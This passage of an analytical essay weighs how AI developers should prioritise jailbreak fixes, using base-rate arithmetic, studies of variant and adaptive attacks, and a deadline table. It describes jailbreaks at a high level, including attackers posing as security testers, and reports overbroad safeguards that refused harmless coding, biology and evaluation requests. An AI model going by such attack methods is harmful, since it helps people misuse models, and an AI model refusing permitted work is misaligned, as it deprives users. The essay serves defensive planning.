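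FAR.AI appears not to have published new costs since July, although all four developers have released newer models. On 1 December, Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks that covers some of these models. According to iAfrica, it found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. The published figures can't be used to update FAR.AI's table because they measure how often attacks succeed or models misbehave, not the cost of finding a jailbreak.

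### Twenty-five harmful jailbreaks among 5,000

Suppose researchers report 5,000 jailbreaks and attackers later use 25 of them for harm. Suppose also that a predictor correctly flags 80% of those 25, which would be an impressive result, and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Used for harm | Not used for harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 20 | 249 | 269 |
| No alert | 5 | 4,726 | 4,731 |
| Total | 25 | 4,975 | 5,000 |

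Of the 269 alerts, 249 are false, or about 93%. The predictor still helps, because a flagged jailbreak has a 7.4% chance of harmful use, compared with 0.5% for all reported jailbreaks and 0.1% for those without an alert. Investigating every alert would take about 5% of the work of checking every report and would catch 20 of the 25 jailbreaks used for harm. The false alerts are acceptable if each leads to an hour's investigation, but not if each leads to an emergency classifier update that blocks honest users.

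If the predictor wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless jailbreaks instead of 5%, it would raise about 50 false alerts, and 29% of all its alerts would be right. For half of its alerts to be right, it could wrongly flag only 0.4% of the harmless jailbreaks.

EPSS's task is easier because the events it predicts are more common. In its December 2022 test, attackers tried to exploit about 4% of all flaws. At that rate, 200 of the 5,000 jailbreaks would count as used. The same predictor would raise 160 correct alerts and 240 false ones, so 40% of its alerts would be correct.

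With so few cases, nobody could be sure that the predictor catches 80%, since catching 20 out of 25 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 61% to 91%. Training the predictor would be even harder, because a common rule of thumb in statistics is to have at least ten events per input. That would allow only two inputs, and the table of candidates has six.

Some of the alerts counted as false might be correct. If attackers used another 25 jailbreaks without the developer's knowledge, and the predictor also flagged 80% of those, 20 of the 249 alerts counted as false would be correct. The share of correct alerts would then be 15%, twice what the developer would calculate from the known cases.

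### A fix can remove the evidence

An accurate forecast can look wrong after the developer acts on it. Suppose the predictor flags 100 jailbreaks, each with a 20% chance of harmful use if the developer does nothing. The developer fixes 80 of them immediately, and attackers use four of the other 20. A model retrained on this record of four harmful uses from 100 alerts would estimate the risk at 4% instead of 20%, and the developer might start ignoring jailbreaks like the ones it was right to fix.

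If no attacker ever uses Amazon's technique for jailbreaking Fable 5 to cause harm, for example, that could mean attackers never found it attractive or that Anthropic deployed its new classifier in time to stop them.

Counting only the period when a jailbreak still works partly solves this problem. In the example, the developer would get the right answer, four out of 20, from the 20 unfixed jailbreaks. But this works only if those 20 were as dangerous as the others. Developers have good reason to fix the most dangerous jailbreaks first, so an estimate based on the unfixed ones will usually be too low.

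After a developer blocks a jailbreak, records from elsewhere can help show whether people still use it, because another developer may take longer to block the same method and people may keep using unpatched copies of an open-weight model. The first developer can also keep counting attempts after its own fix if it can recognise the method when it fails.

### Which of these problems does EPSS have?

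EPSS mostly avoids the problem of fixes because it counts failed attempts, and slow patching gives attackers a reason to keep trying. After a developer fixes a hosted model, attackers soon notice that the method no longer works, and attempts may stop within days. Counting attempts would therefore help a jailbreak predictor less than it helps EPSS.

Prediction is also harder for AI models than for software because a hosted model's safeguards can change under the same name, while a flaw in a numbered version of a program stays in that version. F5 Labs (2026) gave Grok 4.3 a score of 16.25 in the July edition of its security index, where higher is better, and 70.28 in August. The increase might reflect a new safeguard, a different test or different settings, and anyone predicting a jailbreak's use would have to know which. Newer models aren't reliably safer either. Grok 4.3's successor, Grok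 4.5, scored only 45.20 in August, though a later table, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, lists Grok 4.7 at 93.31. FAR.AI's random search also found more universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 than on Grok 4.3.

Software attackers adapt too, but EPSS can adjust to changes in their habits because its sensors record thousands of attacked flaws every month and its developers retrain it on newer data. With 25 cases, a change in attackers' habits would be hard to tell from chance. Attackers who use jailbreaks can also switch models more easily than people who break into company networks can switch victims, since many models will do the same job.

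Publication is one input whose link to future use could change over time. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them because they expected developers to have blocked the exact prompts. Publication may therefore make attackers more likely to try a method but the published wording less likely to work. Which effect is stronger depends on how quickly developers respond, which may vary from year to year.

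Like EPSS, a jailbreak predictor could be useful without data on every attack. If it were trained on one provider's logs, it would predict the attacks that provider is likely to detect, which are only some of the attacks likely to occur.

### Forecasts a developer could make now

A developer could start forecasting without a trained model. For each new jailbreak, it could ask five or so people to separately write down how likely they think it is to be used, before they discuss it. Some should know the safeguards well, and others should follow criminal and state-backed groups. They could start from the Forum's four scores, then add what they know about attackers' interest, which the scores don't measure.

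"Will an attacker use this for harm if we leave it open?" is the most useful question for deciding what to fix, but nobody can check the answer once the developer has fixed the jailbreak. The forecasters should therefore also answer a question that can still be checked after a fix, such as "Will we see a malicious account try this method within 90 days?" A fix might still discourage attempts, so the developer should record the planned fix date with the forecast.

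After the window closes, the developer can compare the forecasts with what happened. EPSS's developers used the Brier score, but when events are this rare, it improves only slightly even if the forecasts get much better. In the 5,000-jailbreak example, giving every jailbreak a 0.5% chance scores 0.00498. Giving 7.4% to those with alerts and 0.1% to the others scores 0.00470, only about 6% better, even though 20 of the 25 harmful jailbreaks had alerts.

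A ranking is easier to judge. If the team has time to investigate 50 jailbreaks a quarter, it can count how many of the jailbreaks attackers later tried were in its top 50. It can also check whether ranking only by success rate, or only by the Forum's scores, would have caught as many. If the experts do no better than the Forum's scores, the developer can save the experts' time.

The forecasts should stay private while the jailbreaks still work, since attackers could use a public list to see which methods the developer regards as least urgent. Developers could still pool the outcomes to collect cases faster. At 25 harmful uses a year, one company would need ten years to collect 250 cases, and by then the models in the oldest cases would probably be long out of service.

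## Should jailbreaks already in use be fixed first?

Developers should usually fix a jailbreak that attackers are using before a similar one that isn't in use. But developers shouldn't wait for signs of use if a jailbreak could help someone cause mass harm, because a single use could do more damage than thousands of uses of a minor jailbreak.

### The argument for fixing exploited flaws first

Software teams rarely spell out why exploited flaws should come first. The argument has four premises:

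1. Capacity is limited, so a team can't fix every open flaw at once.
2. Past use predicts further use. Attackers are more likely to exploit a flaw they have used before than one they have not.
3. The fix stops that use, and most of the harm it would have caused.
4. The harm that occurs before anyone detects an attack is tolerable.

If all four are true, and the flaws would do similar damage, the exploited ones should come first.

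The premise about past use probably holds for jailbreaks. If a jailbreak works and nobody fixes it, attackers who know it have good reason to keep using it, as GTG-1002 did with its cover story. A provider can sometimes interrupt them by banning accounts, but that helps only while few attackers know the method. The other three premises are more doubtful.

### One fix for every user

When attackers began exploiting the OpenSSH flaw, each owner of an Alpine server had to hear about it, find the affected machines and install the update. The companies whose sensors detected the attacks could not do this for them. The KEV catalogue lets people who have to install patches learn of attacks that others have detected.

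With a hosted AI model, one company can see the misuse in its own logs, build the fix and apply it for everyone on its service, so it doesn't need a public list to find that misuse. AI Frontiers also reports that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, so their capacity to make fixes may seem to matter less.

But Resilient Cyber argues that developers need to set priorities because nobody will ever fully solve the problem of jailbreaks. 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme, claims in *one jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* that it knew of 11 working jailbreaks for Fable 5 before the publicised one. 0DIN makes money from such findings, so it has a reason to overstate them, but even a few open jailbreaks would force a developer to choose which to fix first.

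Engineers' time is one limit on how many jailbreaks a developer can fix. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its safeguards. Another limit is how many refusals honest users will accept. If each fix blocked 0.3% of harmless coding requests, twenty fixes could block up to 6%, depending on how much they overlap. Software patches sometimes break things too, but they don't normally make a program refuse a growing share of legitimate work.

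A public signal would still help other developers and companies that run open-weight models. Some business customers may also need one. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep their data on cloud systems they control. Anthropic can still detect misuse, but by default the customer does any human review. A description of what to look for would help a reviewer at a bank or hospital who has never seen a new jailbreak.

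### The fix for Amazon's technique

In response to the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a classifier in June that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The drawback is that Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, though it notifies the user when it does.

That figure applies only to the reported technique. Anthropic says that CAISI, which tested both the old and new safeguards, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but the company gives no success rate from those tests.

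The change led to more refusals of harmless coding requests, and users had already complained before the suspension that Fable 5 was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the original safeguards also kept several independent organisations from fully evaluating the model, because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

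On 1 September Anthropic relaxed the rules with a new model, Fable 5.1. Users may now ask it to find software vulnerabilities, though it still redirects requests to write exploits. Anthropic expects its cyber safeguards to intervene about 60% less often per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Some of that drop comes from permitting work that the old safeguards blocked, not from a more accurate classifier. In *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), a business founder told Axios that his users had wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions.

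Amazon's researchers mostly got Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities, which Anthropic began to generally allow nine weeks after the fix. Honest programmers therefore faced extra refusals partly because the fix blocked something the company soon permitted. This suggests that a fix made under pressure can block more than the developer would choose to block with more time. The fix may still have been right, since the government had restricted the model and Anthropic needed to get it back into service.

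The fix may also have prevented little harm, because the replacement model, Opus 4.8, was one of those that matched Fable 5's results in Anthropic's tests. A user whose request Fable 5 blocked might have got the same help from Opus 4.8, unless Opus 4.8's safeguards also blocked it.

### Does a fix stop variants?

Blocking a reported prompt is much less useful if a slightly altered version still works. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a developer who had seen one example of an attack could block others like it.

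The study tested six kinds of jailbreak on three models. For each kind, the researchers took one successful example and had a language model generate up to 1,000 similar attacks aimed at different harmful requests. They used these to retrain a classifier that inspected users' prompts. Retraining cut the success rate of the same kinds of attack by 99.6%, and of altered versions the classifier had not seen by 93.6%. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

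Most of the benefit came from also training on generated attacks similar to the observed ones. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the observed examples alone, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time across both sets, compared with about 1.3% when they added the generated attacks. A developer that adds only the reported prompt to its training data is therefore likely to miss variants it could have blocked.

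These results are encouraging, but the models are now old, and the researchers prepared the altered attacks in advance. A real attacker can see which prompts fail and try something else. Peng and colleagues warned that attackers who knew how the defence worked might design attacks to evade it.

*Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) tested attacks that adapt in this way. One automated method, which revises its prompts after they fail, succeeded 50% of the time against an undefended AI agent. Two existing defences only reduced its success rate to 39.9% and 35.2%. Neither defence updated itself in response to the attack, so the test doesn't contradict the 2024 results. A fix can work well against an attack the developer has seen but do little to stop someone who keeps changing the attack.

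The obvious response is to keep updating the defence. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) proposes a system that does this using three stores of information, which cover prompts, harmful material and the model's responses. The paper reports an F1 score of 95.8%, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged prompts that really are jailbreaks) and recall (the share of jailbreaks that the system flags). But a high score on a set of attacks doesn't show how long the defence would last against a determined group. Measuring that would require a test in which the attackers and the defence both adapt over weeks or months.

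Developers can also try to repair the model instead of adding a filter. *PatchBench* (2026) supplies cases in which a particular model gave clearly harmful help, so researchers can change the model's internal activity and check whether the behaviour has gone. The benchmark also measures what else the repair breaks. A narrow repair might leave honest users unaffected, but it would still have to block the variants an attacker would try next.

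The best way to order fixes is by how much future misuse each would stop, including misuse through variants of the reported prompt. Testing a fix against that prompt alone can greatly overstate its effect.

### Can any set of guardrails be complete?

Some researchers argue that there will always be another jailbreak. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, the US standards institute, bases his version of this argument on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), he applies similar reasoning to the rules that decide which prompts a model will accept. A journal published the paper in May 2026.

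The proof starts from the fact that a policy against harmful prompts has to cover infinitely many of them, because anyone can make a harmful prompt longer by adding harmless words. It then goes roughly as follows:

1. Choose a large number *n*, and consider the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than *n*."
2. Only finitely many programs have length *n* or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement must therefore be true of infinitely many harmful prompts.
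3. Suppose a checker could prove the statement for one of them. A short program could then search through all possible proofs, find that one and output the prompt.
4. For a large enough *n*, the search program would itself be shorter than *n*. It would have output a prompt that no program that short can output, which is a contradiction.

The checker therefore can't prove some true statements about harmful prompts. Vassilev concludes that some prompts will evade any policy, but he gives little argument for this step. The unprovable statements are about the length of the programs that output a prompt. A filter can block a prompt without proving anything about that length, and a filter that refused every request would let no jailbreak through.

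*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) examines guardrails that decide which programs an AI agent may run. It claims that, for the kinds of danger it covers, no algorithm can block every dangerous program without also blocking some harmless ones, and no finite blacklist can block every dangerous program. The result applies to programs rather than prompts, and it leaves open the option of blocking everything dangerous along with some harmless things. Anthropic's safety margin attempts that compromise in practice, though it doesn't guarantee that every harmful request will be blocked.

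In NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems*, Vassilev recommends constantly searching for new jailbreaks, updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when a jailbreak succeeds. The aim is to make finding jailbreaks too expensive for attackers. The advice is reasonable even if the proof shows less than he claims.

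The cost of finding a jailbreak also affects which ones to fix first. Suppose two jailbreaks give an attacker the same help, but one costs $50 to find and the other costs $5,000. Fixing only the expensive one leaves the attacker's cost at $50. A public jailbreak costs almost nothing to find, which is a reason to fix it early even if nobody has seen an attacker use it.

### Open-weight copies and other models

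The most important decisions about an open-weight model come before release, because a fix can't reach copies that attackers have already downloaded. Attackers may not even need a jailbreak to misuse those copies. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025), which covers the International AI Safety Report, notes that people can adapt open-weight models to bypass their built-in controls. Developers can try to remove dangerous knowledge before release, but a limited amount of further training can often restore it.

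Open-weight models also limit what developers of closed models can achieve by blocking jailbreaks. According to the same article, open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones in late 2025. If that gap still holds, blocking a jailbreak of a closed model may delay attackers' access to a new capability by only months. That delay can be valuable if defenders use it to repair software or prepare for the new kind of attack.

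In other cases, attackers already have access to an equivalent model. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* points out that an open model, Kimi K2.7, could find the same security holes that Fable 5 found in Amazon's report. Attackers can also switch to another company's service. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* warns that one company's safeguard is not enough if the same request succeeds elsewhere, and FAR.AI found large differences in how cheaply it could jailbreak leading models.

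Suppose a jailbreak leads to $100,000 of damage a month. The developer blocks it completely, but attackers responsible for 80% of the damage switch to another model that lets them do 90% as much harm. They still cause 0.8 × 0.9 × $100,000 = $72,000 of damage a month, so the fix prevents only $28,000, even though the misuse recorded in the developer's own logs would fall to zero.

The case for fixing an exploited jailbreak first is stronger when the jailbreak provides help that no other available model can give. If attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere, a fix may mostly move their activity to a place where the developer can't see it.

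### Two jailbreaks compared by expected harm

For many software flaws, early harm is tolerable. If attackers break into a few servers before anyone notices, the victims suffer, but the warning can protect thousands of others. But for some jailbreaks, the first harmful use could be the disaster that the safeguards were supposed to prevent.

Peng and colleagues warned that their own method, responding after an attack, may be inadequate when a single malicious output could directly cause substantial harm. Waiting is safer if an attacker needs many exchanges over a long period, or is likely to try the jailbreak on milder requests first, because the developer then has a chance to notice.

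In a hypothetical case with two jailbreaks, attackers use jailbreak A about 200 times a month, and each use does $1,000 of damage. Nobody has seen an attacker use jailbreak B, but it gives expert-level help towards an attack that would do $10 billion of damage. While the method is private, the chance that someone uses it to carry out such an attack in the next month is 1 in 100,000. Publishing it would raise the chance to 1 in 10,000.

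| | A | B, private | B, published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harmful uses next month | 200 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| Damage per use | $1,000 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected damage | $200,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Share that a fix would prevent | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| Expected damage prevented | $60,000 | $90,000 | $900,000 |

Fixing B prevents more expected damage than fixing A, even before anyone publishes B, so B should come first if the two fixes take equally long. A is expected to do more damage while B is private, but most of A's users could do the same damage with another model, and B has few substitutes. After B is published, fixing it prevents 15 times as much expected damage as fixing A.

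With these figures, B should be fixed first if its monthly chance of causing the disaster is above 1 in 150,000. Searching the developer's logs could not settle whether the chance is that low. Showing with 95% confidence that it is would take 450,000 months (37,500 years) without an attack, by the same arithmetic as for log searches that find nothing.

The answer depends on guesses, which is an obvious weakness. If B's chance were one in a million, fixing it would prevent only $9,000 of expected damage a month, and A should come first. Two sensible experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten or more. If developers accepted any large damage figure multiplied by any small probability, they could end up putting imaginary disasters ahead of every ordinary attack. Before giving B priority, a developer should have experts check that it really provides the dangerous help and that attackers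 can't already get that help elsewhere. A temporary block may be worthwhile while they check.

Anthropic restricted Fable 5's answers about biology before observing any misuse. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company blocked almost all biology queries at launch in June because misuse could be catastrophic. Its assessments had shown that the model could give a malicious user capabilities unavailable elsewhere.

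As a result, doctors, students and people asking about their symptoms lost access to the best model. Anthropic then rewrote the rules behind its classifier, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In August it reported that the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model had fallen by about 85%, although Fable 5 still did not answer professional research questions in areas such as virology. The company says that without the broad block it would have had to delay the whole model by weeks or months. Outsiders can't tell whether the block prevented an attack, but the decision was reasonable given the possible damage.

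### What supporters of exploited-first ordering can reply

A supporter could answer that evidence of use should only raise a jailbreak's priority. If nobody has seen an attacker use B, B keeps the priority that its severity gives it. Similarly, Anthropic's draft scale lets raters raise a jailbreak's level above the calculated score but not lower it.

This reply works if priority means a deadline, but not if it means a place in a queue. If ten exploited jailbreaks move ahead of B in a queue, B drops ten places, even though nobody has lowered its score. With deadlines, B would keep its original date however many other jailbreaks became urgent, as long as the developer had enough staff to meet it.

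A supporter could also say that software teams don't wait for attacks. CISA's Directive 26-04 gives agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws on exposed machines, whether or not anyone has reported exploitation, so a developer that copied software practice would fix B early. This is a good reply, and the example of B therefore counts only against using evidence of attacks as the sole test.

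In its plans for responding to jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations immediately for the most severe class, and gives the example of a jailbreak that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. It doesn't say whether an equally dangerous jailbreak that nobody had used would get the same response. Such a jailbreak should, because by the time the developer saw an attack, much of the damage might already have happened.

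### A rule with deadlines

A developer could combine severity, publication and observed use in a table like this one. The deadlines are illustrative.

| What the jailbreak adds | Private, no known use | Public, no known use | Attackers have used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or nothing beyond other available tools | Next planned update | 30 days | 14 days |
| Substantial help with serious but limited harm | 14 days | 3 days | 1 day |
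| Expert-level help towards mass harm | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day |

The deadline is for containing the jailbreak, which may mean a crude block that the developer later replaces with a more precise one. For many jailbreaks, one day would be too short to build the precise block. The crude block should have a review date so that it doesn't burden honest users indefinitely.

New evidence that a jailbreak has been published or used can shorten the deadline for fixing it, but a search that finds no such evidence can't lengthen the deadline. If the developer and an outside tester disagree about what a jailbreak adds, the developer should use the more serious rating until someone settles the question. This guards against a company's interest in calling its own failures minor.

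When a jailbreak is found in use, the developer should also look for other accounts using the same method and warn any victims it can identify, much as CISA requires agencies to look for intruders as well as patch. The developer should also ask why attackers chose a jailbreak that was rated as adding little, since the raters may have missed something that makes it useful.

If two jailbreaks have the same deadline and the team can't fix both in time, it should start with the one whose fix would prevent more expected harm per day of work. The calculation will be rough, but it accounts for substitutes and how well the fix works.

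### The rule in four cases

| Case | What it adds | Status | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's technique for Fable 5 | Little or nothing, on Anthropic's tests | Private when reported, no known use by attackers | Next planned update |
| GTG-1002's cover story | Substantial help | Attackers have used it | 1 day |
| Jailbreak B | Expert-level help towards mass harm | Private, no known use | 1 day |
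| Invented jailbreak of an open-weight model | Probably little | Public, and criminals use it to write malware | 14 days |

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious Amazon's technique was, so the rule for disputed ratings would have given Anthropic 14 days to fix it, rather than until its next planned update. The model was out of service for about that long. Once CAISI or another independent tester had confirmed that weaker models could do the same, the deadline could have gone back to the next planned update. Techzine later published what was reportedly the wording of the prompt. If the report was accurate, the technique became public, which would have brought a 30-day deadline.

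The one-day deadline is easy to justify for GTG-1002's cover story, because the group had broken into real organisations, but a good fix is hard to find. Honest security workers also tell Claude that they are testing defences, so blocking everyone who makes that claim would harm the people who most need the model's help. The developer could immediately suspend the accounts involved and look for similar activity. In the longer term, it could check who its users are. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives vetted security workers access to certain models with fewer cyber restrictions, so the company can be more sceptical when unvetted users make the same claim.

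**Jailbreak B.** The developer would block a broad range of requests within a day, then spend the following weeks letting harmless ones through again, as Anthropic did with biology. If experts found that B's answers were wrong or already in textbooks, the developer could lift the block sooner. If someone published B in the meantime, the deadline would stay the same, but the developer would have more reason to put extra staff on the fix and warn other companies.

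The jailbreak of the open-weight model probably adds little for anyone able to run a private copy, because they could retrain the model to remove its safeguards. It may still help criminals who lack the skill or hardware to do that and rely on a hosted service. The developer should fix its own service within 14 days and tell other companies that host the model what to block. Like server owners who use the KEV catalogue, those companies have to install the protection themselves, so they need a public or shared warning. No deadline will affect criminals' private copies, so once the hosted services are protected, the developer's time is probably better spent on the safeguards of its next release.
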